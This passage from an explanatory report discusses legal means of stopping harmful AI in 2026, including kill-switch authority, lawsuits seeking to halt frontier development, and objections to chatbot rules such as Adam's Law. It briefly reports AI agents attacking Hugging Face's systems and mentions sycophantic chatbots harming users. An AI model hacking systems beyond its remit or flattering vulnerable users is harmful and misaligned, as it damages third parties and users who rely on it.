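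Perez also looked at what was missing when someone could have stopped a system but did not. For informational, economic and societal harm, it was mostly legal authority or an institution to use it, while for agents and physical harm it was mostly the technical means. A single "kill switch" law would therefore not solve both problems. OpenAI can withdraw a chatbot within minutes, so regulators mainly need the authority to order it to, but an order to stop an agent on thousands of private computers might have no effect.

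Courts can already intervene on a small scale. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge kept one man's ChatGPT account blocked after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used it to generate false clinical reports about her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The U.S. government intervened on a much larger scale in June, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone until it had improved a safeguard. Perez points out that the order relied on export controls because no law specifically covers stopping dangerous AI.

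Traceability would make it easier to stop harmful AI agents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's defenders halted the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI identified its own agents as the source four days later. If the agents had attacked several companies at once, the victims would not have known whom to ask to shut them down.

### A consumer lawsuit to halt frontier development

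On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs include Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. According to Athrappully, they want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

The nonprofits rely on Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. They argue that the companies violate the state's policy on safe AI development, create a public nuisance and endanger other people's computer systems. As evidence, they cite recent hacking by AI agents and the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy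 groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, a type of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 in a case against the insurer Aetna. They will probably find it harder to persuade a judge to stop an entire field of research because of a disaster that has not happened. The nonprofits' lawsuit also gives companies a reason to say less about risk, since their frank statements are now evidence against them.

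State governments have combined the two concerns more directly in lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and asked the court in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's alleged role in self-harm and violence also want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

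The proposed halt would do little for people chatbots are harming now, because every existing model could stay on the market, including the most sycophantic. A company could still release a safer model of equal ability, but it might have to withhold one that was both safer and more capable. An order to fix or withdraw a particular product would be more useful to the families in the chatbot cases.

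### Objections to regulation

Companies and trade groups object mainly to the cost and detail of the rules. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called a draft of Adam's Law too prescriptive, and another group said it would burden startups disproportionately. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032. The exemption addresses the complaint about startups, but it probably also covers many companion apps. OpenAI publicly supported the law on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

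Rules can also take away benefits. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that a blanket ban on warm or intimate replies would deprive isolated people of support and push some of them toward downloadable models that nobody supervises. They add that a colder chatbot can also hurt people, especially those whose distress comes from not being believed. But Kirk and colleagues found that after a month, people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot were no healthier than people who used a colder one, so most users might lose little from moderate limits on warmth.

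Adults can reasonably object that the state should not choose their companions for them. Adam's Law protects children, but a company that does not check ages must apply the children's limits to everyone. Adults could not talk to its chatbot for more than two hours a day until the company learned their age. The law lets companies get a user's age from a phone's operating system or app store, which is less intrusive than sending an identity document to every chatbot company.

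Xu and colleagues also criticize rules that single out vulnerable groups, because a person's vulnerability can change, for example after a divorce or a diagnosis. They would have chatbots respond to signs of danger in the conversation, whoever the user is. They accept that children are a special case, because a chatbot may shape a child's expectations of relationships without any visible sign of trouble. Their approach would interfere little with most adults, but it requires software to monitor every conversation closely. Detection also helps only if someone acts on it, and Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI failed to do so.

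The evidence for particular limits is weak. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial used ChatGPT far too little to show whether two hours a day is the right limit for anyone, let alone a 13-year-old. Supporters can answer that waiting for proof also puts children at risk, and that lawmakers can change a limit that proves wrong. Researchers could test whether the limits work by comparing emergency visits for self-harm among teenagers in California and other states after July 2027, unless companies apply the same limits everywhere.

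The more harm a rule would do if it turned out to be unnecessary, the more evidence it should require. An unnecessary duty to report incidents would waste some staff time, while an unnecessary halt to frontier development could delay medical treatments and other discoveries for years. Supporters of a halt in California therefore have to show that the danger is serious and that the halt would reduce it rather than move the work elsewhere.
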